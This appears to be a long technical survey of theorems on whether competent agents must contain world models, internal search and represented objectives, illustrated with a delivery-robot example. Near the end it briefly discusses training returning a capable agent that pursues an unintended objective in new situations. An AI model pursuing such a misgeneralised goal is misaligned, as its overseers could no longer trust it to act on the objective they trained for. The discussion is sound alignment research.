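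A robot that always tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives succeeds with probability one half if it then carries out its choice perfectly. The best possible chance can't exceed 1, so this robot has a failure rate of at most one half on every such goal, and its first moves contain no information about the door. The theorem therefore requires $\delta < 1/2$. Below that level, the robot must favour the likelier alternative whenever its chance exceeds

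$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ this is about 0.56. In the earlier example of ten pushes at a door that opens with probability 0.3, "at most three successes" has probability 0.65, so the robot must choose it at least 78 per cent of the time.

The tester finds the value of $k$ at which the robot's preference changes. With $L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, the error at goal depth $n$ is at most

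$$\sqrt{\frac{4P(1-P)L}{n-1}} + \frac{4L/3 + 2}{n-1}.$$

For the sticking door with 50 pushes (a depth of 101) and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for deterministic policies. Both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so randomness makes the estimate worse, but a competent policy still has to encode the dynamics. Cifuentes compares this with testing whether a number is prime, where the randomised Miller-Rabin test relies on simpler mathematics than the deterministic AKS algorithm.

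### What the theorem recovers when the state is hidden

Cifuentes then lets the policy receive observations instead of the state and proves the same bound. Random actions are more useful here. Suppose two rooms look identical and the robot has to take a different door in each to get out. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same door in both and never leaves, while one that picks doors at random eventually gets out.

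The theorem recovers the probability that a given action takes the environment from one true state to another. It doesn't recover the probability that each state produces each observation, the current state, or the robot's beliefs about the current state.

This holds even if every room produces the same sensor reading, so that the robot can't tell when it has reached the sticking door. Random wandering is enough for these goals, so the robot's chance of at most two successes is the same as if it could see, though it may achieve the goal without being able to detect that it has. Its first move still depends on the door's true probability, because the goal refers to the door and the rooms by their true identities.

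If goals were stated only in terms of observations, a robot that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without any information about the building. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities one could recover from a policy that is good at such goals. The extension thus removes an assumption from the theorem but doesn't show that a robot has to infer anything from what it observes, which a robot working behind closed doors would need to do.

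### Goals with two alternatives

Cifuentes also reduces the set of goals a policy must handle. The goal "at most two successes in ten pushes, or more than two" is a list of 1,024 alternative sequences when written out in full. Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives the goal's width and proves that, for deterministic policies, a version of the theorem needs only goals of width 2. For a fixed number of states and actions, the number of such goals grows exponentially with $n$ instead of doubly exponentially.

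The two alternatives are a run of $r$ successes and a run of $s$ failures, the same kind of comparison that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment. An optimal policy chooses the successes when $P^r > (1-P)^s$. If the tester fixes $s$ and raises $r$, the policy switches to the failures when $r/s$ passes $\ln(1-P)/\ln P$. The tester therefore learns this ratio to within $1/s$ and can solve for $P$. The error is of order $\log n / n$, which shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

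For the sticking door with $s = 50$, fourteen successes in a row are more likely than fifty failures, but fifteen are not, so the probability of success must be between 0.292 and 0.302. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ has to switch at the same point, because each extra success multiplies the probability of the run by 0.3, and the probabilities of the two runs are therefore rarely within 10 per cent of each other. Cifuentes proves the faster rate for any $\delta$ below one half, at about three times the depth.

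The faster rate comes from goals that are very unlikely to be achieved. Fifty failures in a row have a probability of about 1 in 56 million, and fourteen successes about 1 in 21 million. A tester measuring the robot's failure rate by observation would have to wait a very long time to see it achieve one of these goals even once. Goals near the switching point in the original procedure are achieved about half the time, so it is much easier to check whether a policy satisfies the premise for them. The smaller goal set makes the theorem stronger, since it assumes less, but it probably doesn't make the premise easier to test.

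### Guarantees for one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy without memory can't keep a uniform failure rate at every depth, and conclude that no universal agent can exist. But we can learn little about what capable agents can do from policies without memory. Suppose a robot starts in the middle room of three in a row, and its goal is to visit the left-hand room and then the right-hand room. Under a deterministic policy without memory, it must always leave the middle room in the same direction, so it never visits both, and its failure rate is already 1 at a depth of 2.

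Their positive result doesn't depend on this argument. It concerns goals whose best possible chance of success depends on a single transition probability $P$. The tester offers a choice between *exactly* $r$ successes and *exactly* $r+1$ successes in $n$ trials. The ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{P(r+1 \text{ successes})}{P(r \text{ successes})} = \frac{n-r}{r+1} \cdot \frac{P}{1-P},$$

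so an optimal policy prefers $r+1$ when $P$ is greater than $(r+1)/(n+1)$. The switching points divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ equal steps. If the policy first prefers $r$ at $r = r^*$, the estimate is the middle of the step, $(r^* + 0.5)/(n+1)$. With 100 pushes at the sticking door, an optimal robot switches at 30, which gives an estimate of 0.302.

For a failure rate $\delta$ below one half, the error is at most

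$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta} P(1-P).$$

When $P = 0.3$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.03, compared with about 0.07 from the 2025 theorem. The advantage disappears as $n$ grows:

| $n$ | Bound of Lu and colleagues | Bound of Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.007 |

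The older bound is tighter from about $n = 630$ onward. The newer bound can't fall below $\delta P(1-P)/(1-2\delta)$, because neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally likely as $n$ grows. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ can choose the worse alternative over a range of success counts near the most likely one, and that range widens in proportion to $n$, so more trials don't narrow the estimate.

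The comparison at $n = 100$ also makes the newer bound look slightly better than it is. Lu and colleagues call $n$ the goal depth, but their algorithm uses it as the number of trials. If each trial counts as two sub-goals, as in the 2025 theorem, 50 trials have a depth of 101, and the newer bound at that depth is about 0.04.

The certification algorithm gives the policy these comparisons and computes which values of $P$ would make all its choices consistent with a failure rate of $\delta$. It certifies the transition if the true value of $P$ is among them, so it needs the true probability as an input. Lu and colleagues reply that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements can often supply that probability, and that the estimate uses only the policy's choices. This is a fair defence of using the algorithm to audit what a policy encodes, but the algorithm cannot discover unknown dynamics,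 which the 2025 procedure was meant to do.

In the experiments, certified transitions had smaller errors than the rest, but this is largely expected because the algorithm's filter selects them by comparing the policy's choices with the truth. A more informative test used a maze with 625 states, where the agent planned routes with an incomplete model built from its own experience. It consistently found near-optimal routes to a key and a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper at uncertified ones. This suggests that certification can predict where an agent will be reliable, at least if the agent plans with an explicit model.

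Lu and colleagues also prove that an observer can't reliably infer an environment's dynamics just by assuming that the agent is competent. If a policy's shortfall is greater than $\gamma$ on every goal in some set, then for any $\delta$ smaller than $\gamma$, there is a false model of the environment in which the same policy has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on those goals. An observer who mistook a clumsy robot for a skilled one could therefore infer the wrong layout for the building it's in.

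### The information in a policy with one goal

All the results based on the 2025 theorem need a policy that accepts many goals. Harwood and colleagues instead ask how much information about the environment a policy contains if it is optimal for a single reward function. Their result covers reward collected over many steps, while the Touchette-Lloyd bound concerns the entropy removed by one action.

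The environment has $N$ states and $M$ actions, and the observer initially considers all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely. The policy is deterministic, has no memory and sees the state, so it amounts to a list of one action per state, and there are $M^N$ such lists. The reward depends only on the state and must differ between at least two states. Harwood and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the reward function and learns which policy is optimal gains exactly

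$$I(\text{environment}; \text{optimal policy}) = N \log_2 M \text{ bits}.$$

The main step is a symmetry argument. For any two policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ and any environment $x$, we get a new environment $g(x)$ by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where those actions differ. Policy $\pi_j$ then moves between states in $g(x)$ with the same probabilities as $\pi_i$ does in $x$. So if $\pi_i$ is optimal in $x$, then $\pi_j$ is optimal in $g(x)$.

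The swap only exchanges coordinates in the space of environments, so it preserves volume, and repeating it restores the original environment. The region where $\pi_i$ is optimal therefore has the same volume as the region where $\pi_j$ is. Two policies tie only on a set with no volume, because the difference between their total rewards is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities and isn't zero everywhere. The $M^N$ policies therefore divide the space into parts of equal volume, and learning which part contains the environment gives $\log_2 M^N = N \log_2 M$ bits.

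For a robot in a world with three rooms and two actions, there are eight policies, so knowing the optimal one gives 3 bits. A full description of the environment needs 12 real numbers, because each of the six combinations of room and action has three possible results whose probabilities add up to 1. The 3 bits narrow the environment down to one eighth of the possibilities, but they don't fix any of the 12 numbers.

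The figure is the same for every qualifying reward function, whether rewards are discounted, summed over a finite number of steps or averaged over the long run. Giving more weight to later rewards doesn't increase the information in the robot's policy. One exception is when only the first step counts and the robot can't start in some of the rooms, because its moves in those rooms then don't affect its reward.

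The exact result depends on the observer's prior. It still holds for any prior that does not change when the actions are relabelled, but real actions usually have known meanings. If an observer were already 90 per cent sure of the best action in each of the three rooms, independently, learning the optimal policy would give only about 1.4 bits. Harwood and colleagues show that one policy of this type can provide at most $N \log_2 M$ bits on average.

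It is also the number of bits needed to write the policy down. So the theorem implies that no part of an optimal policy's description is wasted, but not that the policy contains anything besides a list of moves. Of the four definitions of a world model, the theorem supports only statistical dependence. Optimal policies for $k$ different rewards could together contain at most $k$ times as many bits, which helps explain why the theorems that recover every transition probability need so many goals. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies, memory and hidden states for future work.

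### Average regret and memory

Nayebi relaxes several of these assumptions at once. In the fully visible case, the policy may act at random, and only its *average* regret over all transitions and values of $k$ has to be low. The robot's troublesome basement door is no longer a problem, because it adds only its share to the average. The conclusion is also weaker. It bounds only the average error, so a few transitions can still be badly wrong. One form of the bound is roughly $1.7/\sqrt{N} + 1.5\bar\delta$ for $N$ trials and average regret $\bar\delta$. With 10,000 trials and an average regret of 0.02, that is about 0.05.

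Unlike Cifuentes, Nayebi phrases the goals in terms of observations when the state is hidden. The policy bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given kind of observation. Nayebi proves that fair bets aren't enough to recover the probabilities, even from an optimal policy, because the right bet is the same whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. If the policy instead chooses between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, the tester can vary that chance to find where the policy switches, and so estimate the event's probability. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

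Nayebi also shows that memory is necessary. Suppose the robot earlier passed a panel that gave the lift either a 0.9 or a 0.2 chance of working, and everything it sees now is the same in both cases. If its memory doesn't distinguish the cases, it must bet the same way in both, and its average regret over the two is at least 0.375. This is closer to what one would want from a theorem about hidden states than Cifuentes's result, which random wandering can satisfy. But the tasks explicitly test prediction, so it is not very surprising that a policy that predicts well must retain the information its predictions depend on. Like Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, the theorem requires only that the memory distinguish the two cases.

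*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) narrows the conclusion in another way. It shows that if an agent reliably achieves a set of intended effects, its policy encodes a partial world model covering the actions that produce them. The model's error again shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it increases rapidly if the intended effects poorly describe what the actions do.

The assumptions and conclusions of the four main results are as follows, with Cifuentes's two versions in separate rows:

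| Result | Required performance | Other assumptions | What an observer can recover | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Low regret for one utility after all mixtures of local interventions | Known utility function; decisions don't affect the relevant environment variables; almost all environments | The causal network upstream of the utility | Error proportional to regret when regret is small |
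| Cifuentes, random policies | $\delta < 1/2$ on all goals up to depth $n$ | Goals refer to true states, which may be hidden from the policy | All transition probabilities between true states | Error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Cifuentes, two alternatives | $\delta < 1/2$ on goals of width 2 | Deterministic policy; visible state | All transition probabilities | Error of order $\log n / n$ |
| Lu and colleagues | $\delta < 1/2$ on goals about one transition | Deterministic policy; visible state; certification needs the true probability | The probability of that transition | Error of order $1/n + \delta$ |
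| Harwood and colleagues | Optimal for one reward function | Deterministic policy without memory; visible state; prior treats actions alike | Which of $M^N$ equal regions contains the environment | Exactly $N \log_2 M$ bits |

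## Whether competence requires an internal search process

The agent-like structure conjecture also requires a process that searches for plans, and a policy can encode a world model without such a process. Nobody appears to have published a general theorem that competence requires search. The support for this claim consists of an informal argument about computational resources, complexity results that support parts of that argument, and an October 2026 theorem about policies written in one language.

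### Three definitions of search

Researchers have no agreed definition of search. The essay *Searching for Search* starts from clear examples, in which a system optimises an objective it represents explicitly, but concedes that for the wider class of algorithms "we don't even know what 'search' is".

The narrowest definition in use is enumeration, where a system generates possible actions or plans, predicts what each would lead to and scores the results. Wentworth calls this brute-force search and prefers to define search by its interface, as a nearly isolated part that takes in problems from a fairly broad range and returns plans that solve them. The loosest definition concerns only behaviour. It covers any system that acts as a planner would, for example by accepting a detour now to avoid a locked door later. The three definitions classify the following systems differently:

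| System | Enumeration | Interface | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route finder | Yes | Yes, if its destinations are a broad enough range of problems | Yes |
| Stored next moves | No | No | Yes |
| Stored complete routes | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Chess network that answers in one pass | Unclear | Not established | Yes |

The route finder works outward from the delivery robot's current room, recording the shortest route to each room it reaches, until it reaches the destination. Most search is less mechanical. Wentworth observes in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) that people with a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and abstractions, and relatively little on listing actions. The interface definition is meant to include this kind of search too.

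Now suppose an engineer runs the route finder overnight for every pair of rooms, stores the results in the robot as a lookup table and deletes the program. The robot takes the same routes as before but no longer enumerates anything. If the table holds only the next door for each pair of rooms, no part of the robot returns a plan. If it holds complete routes, however, the table takes in a destination and returns a plan, which fits the wording of Wentworth's definition. An interface is the behaviour of a part, and a lookup table can reproduce that behaviour just as it can reproduce the behaviour of a whole policy. Only the phrase "fairly broad range" could exclude the table, and Wentworth does not say how broad the range must be.

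Chess engines use stored results such as endgame tables, which hold the outcome of every position with few remaining pieces. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls this "work-reducing information", meaning retained information that lowers the minimum work needed for the same achievement. Many engines combine such tables with calculation, so whether an engine searches can depend on the position. Whether a system has an internal search process can also depend on where one draws its boundary. A robot that sends its destination to an outside route service has such a process only if the service counts as part of the robot.

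A neural network that picks a chess move in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, is harder to classify. Sunehag mentions a transformer that was trained on the values an engine's search had assigned to moves and now plays strongly without searching. The program around the network does no search, but the network itself might still look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of the engine Leela Chess Zero, which processes each square separately. Activity on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, and some components carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple classifier could use this activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with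 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs of several alternative lines, though both varied greatly with the position. This look-ahead resembles enumeration, but the findings do not establish that the network generates candidates and scores each one. The evidence for an interface is weaker still, since the network has one fixed goal and the findings do not isolate a part that takes in problems.

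### The argument from competence to search

The argument starts from Thane Ruthenis's point, in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, that a system facing new kinds of attack needs a general method of extracting solutions from its world model. Ruthenis adds that such general-purpose algorithms seem to exist, and that limits on knowledge, memory and processing capacity should push optimising systems towards them. Wentworth's expected compression argument is similar. Written out, the reasoning has four premises:

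1. A competent system faces too many problems to store a solution to each.
2. Each problem needs a solution suited to it.
3. The cheapest way to produce these solutions is a general procedure that the system can reuse.
4. Whatever process selects the system favours the cheapest way.

The first premise has solid formal support, because counting arguments show that no physically possible memory can hold a separate answer for every case in a varied enough class.

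The second is true in some environments and false in others. There are about $3.7 \times 10^{16}$ ways to ask a robot to visit ten of 50 rooms in a set order, but it can follow all of them by chaining together the 2,450 stored doors. Long plans don't necessarily require search either. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A player can make all of them by alternating between moving the smallest disc one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move with another disc.

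Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*. They used a language model to write policies for standard planning problems, each a short set of rules for all the tasks in a domain. Of the 43 policies, 32 contain no rule that calls for search. One of these, for a transport domain in which vehicles deliver packages, has only eight rules.

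"Without search" here means only that the policy never has to go back and try another option. The policy's rules can refer to features of the current situation, including the length of the shortest path between two places. Computing that length is itself a route-finding problem, so a policy that never backtracks over its actions may still enumerate routes whenever it evaluates a feature.

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) partly supports the third premise. One of its environments can be pictured as a robot in a control room with $n$ switches and a list of $n$ conditions, each of the form "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on". The robot can give up at once for half a point. Otherwise it sets the switches one by one and scores a point if every condition holds. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the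 effect of any move and the score, but the best first move depends on whether any of the $2^n$ settings satisfies every condition.

This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, but most computer scientists believe no such method exists, that is, that $P \ne NP$.

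So the rules of an environment can be far simpler than the best policy for it, which is a reason to store the rules and work out the moves as needed. But a planner that starts from the rules still has to solve 3-SAT, so the result does not show that the moves can be worked out quickly. An earlier paper, *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023), describes environments where simple circuits of fixed depth can compute the rules but need exponential size to compute the long-run value of each action. Feng and Zhong point out that this difficulty disappears if the circuits may also use gates that take a majority vote, which ordinary neural networks can imitate.

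Feng and Zhong also give an example that counts against the premise. An agent evaluates the gates of a logic circuit one at a time, and its reward depends on the circuit's final output. Small circuits of fixed depth can compute both the rules and the best moves, but computing the expected reward is much harder. An agent can therefore act optimally without being able to compute how much reward each option would bring.

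The most efficient program depends on how scarce memory is relative to time. Suppose the robot starts at the mail room and has to make the shortest round trip through ten of the building's 50 other rooms. A program of a few lines can compare all 3,628,800 orders every time it gets a request. A table with the best order for each of the 10.3 billion sets of ten rooms takes up about 77 gigabytes, but needs only one lookup per request. A robot with a large disk and a slow processor would do better with the table. Similarly, Alex Flint argues in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* that anyone can connect a very general modelling and planning program, such as an approximation of AIXI, to real sensors and motors, but that it will do nothing interesting because it is too slow.

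The fourth premise is an assumption about the selection process, but neither natural selection nor the training of neural networks simply minimises memory or computing time. Engineers usually fix a network's size before training, so a stored solution carries no direct penalty as long as it fits. The number of layers also limits how many sequential steps the network can carry out in a single pass, which may rule out the procedure that is shortest to write down. Even when the network can run that procedure, training may not find it through small improvements.

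### Why the world-model proofs do not extend to search

Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as a counterpart to planning. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, while their procedure recovers the model from a policy and its goals. The procedure depends only on the policy's choices, so it works equally well whether the policy plans at run time or uses stored results.

A lookup table can make the same choices as a planner over a finite set of goals and runs of limited length, without enumerating anything. So the lookup table that refutes the simplest form of the conjecture also rules out any theorem that derives enumeration from behaviour alone.

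The world-model theorems avoid this problem because their conclusion is also about behaviour. One can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of either the planner or the table. The corresponding conclusion for search would be that the policy behaves like a planner, but a system that reliably achieves many-step goals already behaves that way, so there would be little left to prove.

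Theorems about memory have the same limitation, even though they concern something inside the policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers two environments that look the same at some point but require incompatible actions there, such as two buildings with identical corridors where a robot must turn left in one building and right in the other. Yamin and colleagues prove that any policy that is near-optimal in both environments must have a different distribution of memory contents in each at that point. They also prove that if the memory contains enough information to estimate the values of related goals, one can approximately reconstruct the local dynamics from it. They say that memory supports planning, but precomputed values would provide the same information. Nayebi's results on average regret imply a form of modularity, but not a search process.

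### Computational hardness as a proof strategy

Behaviour alone cannot establish that a policy searches, so a theorem about search has to limit the policy's resources. A memory limit can exclude stored plans, and a hardness assumption, such as $P \ne NP$, can exclude quick rules that get the right answer without search. The time limit must then be long enough for search to succeed.

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) shows a limit on the first two of these. Liberatore considers environments with compact descriptions and allows unlimited time to prepare for each one. He proves that if every such environment had a polynomial-size data structure from which the best action could be computed in polynomial time, then every problem in NP would have small circuits, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Some environments therefore probably have no compact store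 of plans that is also quick to use.

The difficulty is that a "data structure" can be anything, including a world model together with a planner. The theorem thus excludes quick planners along with stored plans. In the table, "small" and "short" mean polynomial in the size of the environment's description:

| Memory | Time per move | What can act optimally in every such environment |
|---|---|---|
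| Small | Short | Nothing, if the hardness assumption is true |
| Huge | Short | A lookup table |
| Small | Long | A program that works through the possibilities |

Only the last row could support the conjecture, and practical cases of this kind exist. For example, a control room with 30 switches has about $10^{160}$ possible lists of 30 conditions, far too many to store answers for, but a computer can try all 1.1 billion switch settings in seconds. However, assumptions such as $P \ne NP$ concern how fast the work grows as problems get larger, and don't imply that any particular problem with 30 switches is hard.

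Liberatore's result also applies only to exactly optimal policies. In his proof, the agent bets on whether any setting of $n$ variables satisfies a long list of random conditions. A bet on "none" always gives a reward of 2. After a bet on "some", a setting is drawn at random, and the reward is $2^{n+1}$ if it satisfies every condition and 1 if it doesn't. With ten variables there are 8,000 conditions, and any given setting satisfies all of them with probability $(7/8)^{8{,}000}$. A policy that always bets on "none" therefore needs neither search nor memory to come within far less than $10^{-100}$ of the best possible average reward.

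Approximation can make more ordinary tasks easier too. Finding the shortest round trip through many rooms is hard, but a quick method from the 1970s always finds a trip at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. A theorem about merely competent systems would need problems on which quick methods do badly on average, even when approximate solutions count as successes. Cryptography relies on the assumption that problems like these exist.

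The hardest step would be to show that a large amount of computation implies search. Lower bounds in complexity theory concern how much time or memory a task takes, and usually don't determine how a program organises its work. For example, a program can solve 3-SAT by combining conditions to eliminate variables one at a time, without testing a complete setting of the variables. Flint's algorithm that mixes modelling with planning would also satisfy any lower bound on computing time.

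Drexler and colleagues manage this step by restricting policies to rules that pick out objects and apply actions to them. An ordinary rule has to work for every option it allows, but a "choose" rule needs only one option to work, so the program tries them in turn and backtracks if later steps fail. In the puzzle Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, a legal push may leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. A choose rule lets the program go back and try a different box.

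They also require the policy to pass a test that proves, from how the rules change certain quantities, that every run ends. Their main theorem is that every run then has length at most polynomial in the number of objects. Each step of a policy without choose rules also takes polynomial time. If such a policy solves every solvable task in a class, running it determines in polynomial time whether a given task is solvable. When deciding solvability is NP-hard for the class, no such policy can solve every solvable task in it unless $P = NP$.

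The same holds if the number of real choices in a run, called the choice depth, never exceeds some constant. With at most $B$ options per choice and a choice depth of at most $k$, the program tries at most $1 + B + B^2 + \dots + B^k$ sequences of choices. So if $P \ne NP$, any policy of this type that solves the whole class must contain choose rules, and its choice depth must grow without limit across the class.

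This is the closest existing result to a theorem that competence requires search. It draws a conclusion about mechanism from a premise about performance and a hardness assumption, although the mechanism is close to enumeration and need not have Wentworth's interface. Much of the conclusion depends on the language used, because only its choose rules can make the total work more than polynomial. A program in an ordinary language could do the extra work without such rules.

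The premise also requires more than practical competence. The policy has to solve every solvable task in the class, and Drexler and colleagues note that none of their policies can do this for Sokoban unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. Yet one of their Sokoban policies solved its validation tasks with at most seven real choices per successful run and at most seven options per choice, which allows no more than 960,800 sequences of choices.

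A different restriction can force enumeration without any unproved assumption. Suppose a robot has a built-in simulator that it can run but not inspect, and exactly one of $N$ equally likely plans works. If it simulates $q$ plans and guesses among the rest when none works, its chance of success is $(q+1)/N$. To succeed 90 per cent of the time with 1,000 plans, it must be able to simulate at least 899. This argument assumes that the robot already has a separate world model and that a failed plan gives no clue about which others might work. The second assumption fails when the plans are routes through a building, because finding one locked door rules out every route through that door.

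## Whether competence requires a represented objective

The last claim of the agent-like structure conjecture is that a competent system has a represented objective, a component that specifies which outcomes the system plans to bring about. A planner needs something to rank its plans by, but no published theorem appears to derive such a component from competence. One difficulty is that "objective" can mean something an observer attributes to a system, something a user supplies to it, or something it stores and consults when choosing.

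### Attributed, supplied and stored objectives

Suppose a user turns a thermostat's dial to 20°C. The dial stores the user's objective, because its position determines when the switch trips. An observer who finds that the room stays near 20°C can attribute the same objective to the thermostat without seeing the dial.

A thermostat with a fixed setting may control the room equally well, so the observer attributes the same objective to it, although no user supplies one. A digital model might store the number 20 and compare each reading with it. In a mechanical model with metal strips, the strips that measure the temperature are also the only part that specifies the target.

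The third case is a delivery robot that follows instructions. If every observation repeats the instruction, the robot can use it to choose a move and then discard it.

| System | Attributed | Supplied | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a dial | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the dial's position |
| Thermostat with a fixed setting | Yes | No | Only if a separate part holds the setting |
| Instruction-following robot | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily, if the instruction is repeated |

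The conjecture is about stored objectives, but most of the relevant theorems are about attributed ones.

### What Savage's theorem gives

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 concerns preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Taking the lift, for example, leads to a quick delivery if the lift works and a long delay if it doesn't. Savage's axioms require preferences to be consistent. They must rank any two acts, contain no cycles and ignore states in which two acts have the same outcome, among other conditions. There is then a probability distribution $P$ over states and a utility function $U$ over outcomes such that, for any acts $f$ and $g$,

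$$f \succeq g \iff \mathbb{E}_P[U(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[U(g)].$$

$P$ is unique, and $U$ is unique except for its zero point and unit. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) stress that the same limit applies to the utility function in the related theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A utility of 4.3 has meaning only as part of a function that expresses a preference.

The theorem establishes that suitable probabilities and utilities exist, but not that the system contains them. A robot could instead store a ranked list of acts and always take the highest one available.

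Richens and colleagues give a starker example, a policy that chooses uniformly at random. An observer can describe it as maximising a utility function that values all outcomes equally, since every action is then optimal. Savage's axioms rule out complete indifference, but the observer could instead attribute to the policy any utility function and the belief that none of the available actions affects the outcome. A robot needs only a source of random numbers to follow this policy.

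Deterministic behaviour is no harder to describe in this way. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats an older observation that any behaviour, even that of a creature that just twitches, maximises some utility function. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version for systems that respond to observations, where an observer attributes to the system both a goal and beliefs about its environment. For any deterministic policy, the observer can attribute the belief that any departure from the policy would permanently end any chance of success, which makes the policy uniquely optimal.

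McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an attribution would rarely if ever be a useful explanation, but their framework cannot yet rank attributions. Description length is one possible criterion, since stating this goal takes about as many bits as stating the policy.

### One policy and two rewards

Even an observer who knows the environment, and knows that the agent is optimal, often can't determine the objective. Suppose a building has a lobby, a kitchen and a mail room in a row. At each step the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring room, then receives the reward for the room it is in. Each reward counts for 80 per cent of one received a step earlier. The robot always heads for the mail room and stays there. Two possible reward functions are:

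| | Lobby | Kitchen | Mail room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

From the kitchen, moving to the mail room and staying there is worth $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 5$ under both rewards. Under B, staying in the kitchen instead is worth only 2.5. From the lobby, the robot has to pass through the kitchen anyway. Both rewards therefore have the same unique optimal policy, and no amount of observation in this building can distinguish them.

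Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward that fits a given policy for agents that also value unpredictability in their own choices. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, the possible rewards are

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on unpredictability, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $v$ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. In a world with 20 states, the observer can choose 20 numbers freely. Each choice divides the agent's total reward differently between the present and the future. Even the uniformly random policy fits infinitely many non-constant rewards.

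Training has the same problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but different ones elsewhere. If training may return any capable agent that is optimal in those situations, it can return one that pursues the wrong objective in a new situation. Engineers who train a robot with reward A in the three-room building might get one that pursues reward B elsewhere.

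False beliefs are another source of ambiguity, because an agent that misses the target we expect might have a different target or might be wrong about its environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by reading a map of a grid world from a language model's internal activity, then judging the model's moves against that map.

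### What more environments reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behaviour, and changing the environment can make it much more informative. Suppose the kitchen is now a dead end one step from the lobby, and the mail room is $m$ steps away in the other direction, along corridors that give no reward. Under reward A, the robot goes to the mail room however far it is. Under B, the robot goes there if $m$ is at most 4, but at five steps the mail room is worth only $5 \times 0.8^4 \approx 2.05$, so the robot goes to the kitchen. A tester who knows the discount factor and sees this switch can infer that the kitchen's reward is between 0.41 and 0.51 times the mail room's.

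*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how precisely an agent's rewards can be inferred from its behavior if the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will. The method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. Then, in every other state at once, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Varying the odds reveals how much each state is worth to the agent. For 100 states, about 21 experiments would determine every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

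No experiment can determine the scale's unit or zero point, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and happened to act this way. Real experimenters also have fewer environments to choose from. For the agents Cao and colleagues study, two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a weaker condition for predicting optimal behaviour in a new environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose each environment according to what is still uncertain. Their method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compare it with.

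Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, use changes to the environment to distinguish ends from means. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right for cheese. Its policy adapts to how slippery the floor is and to where the cheese tends to be. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means.

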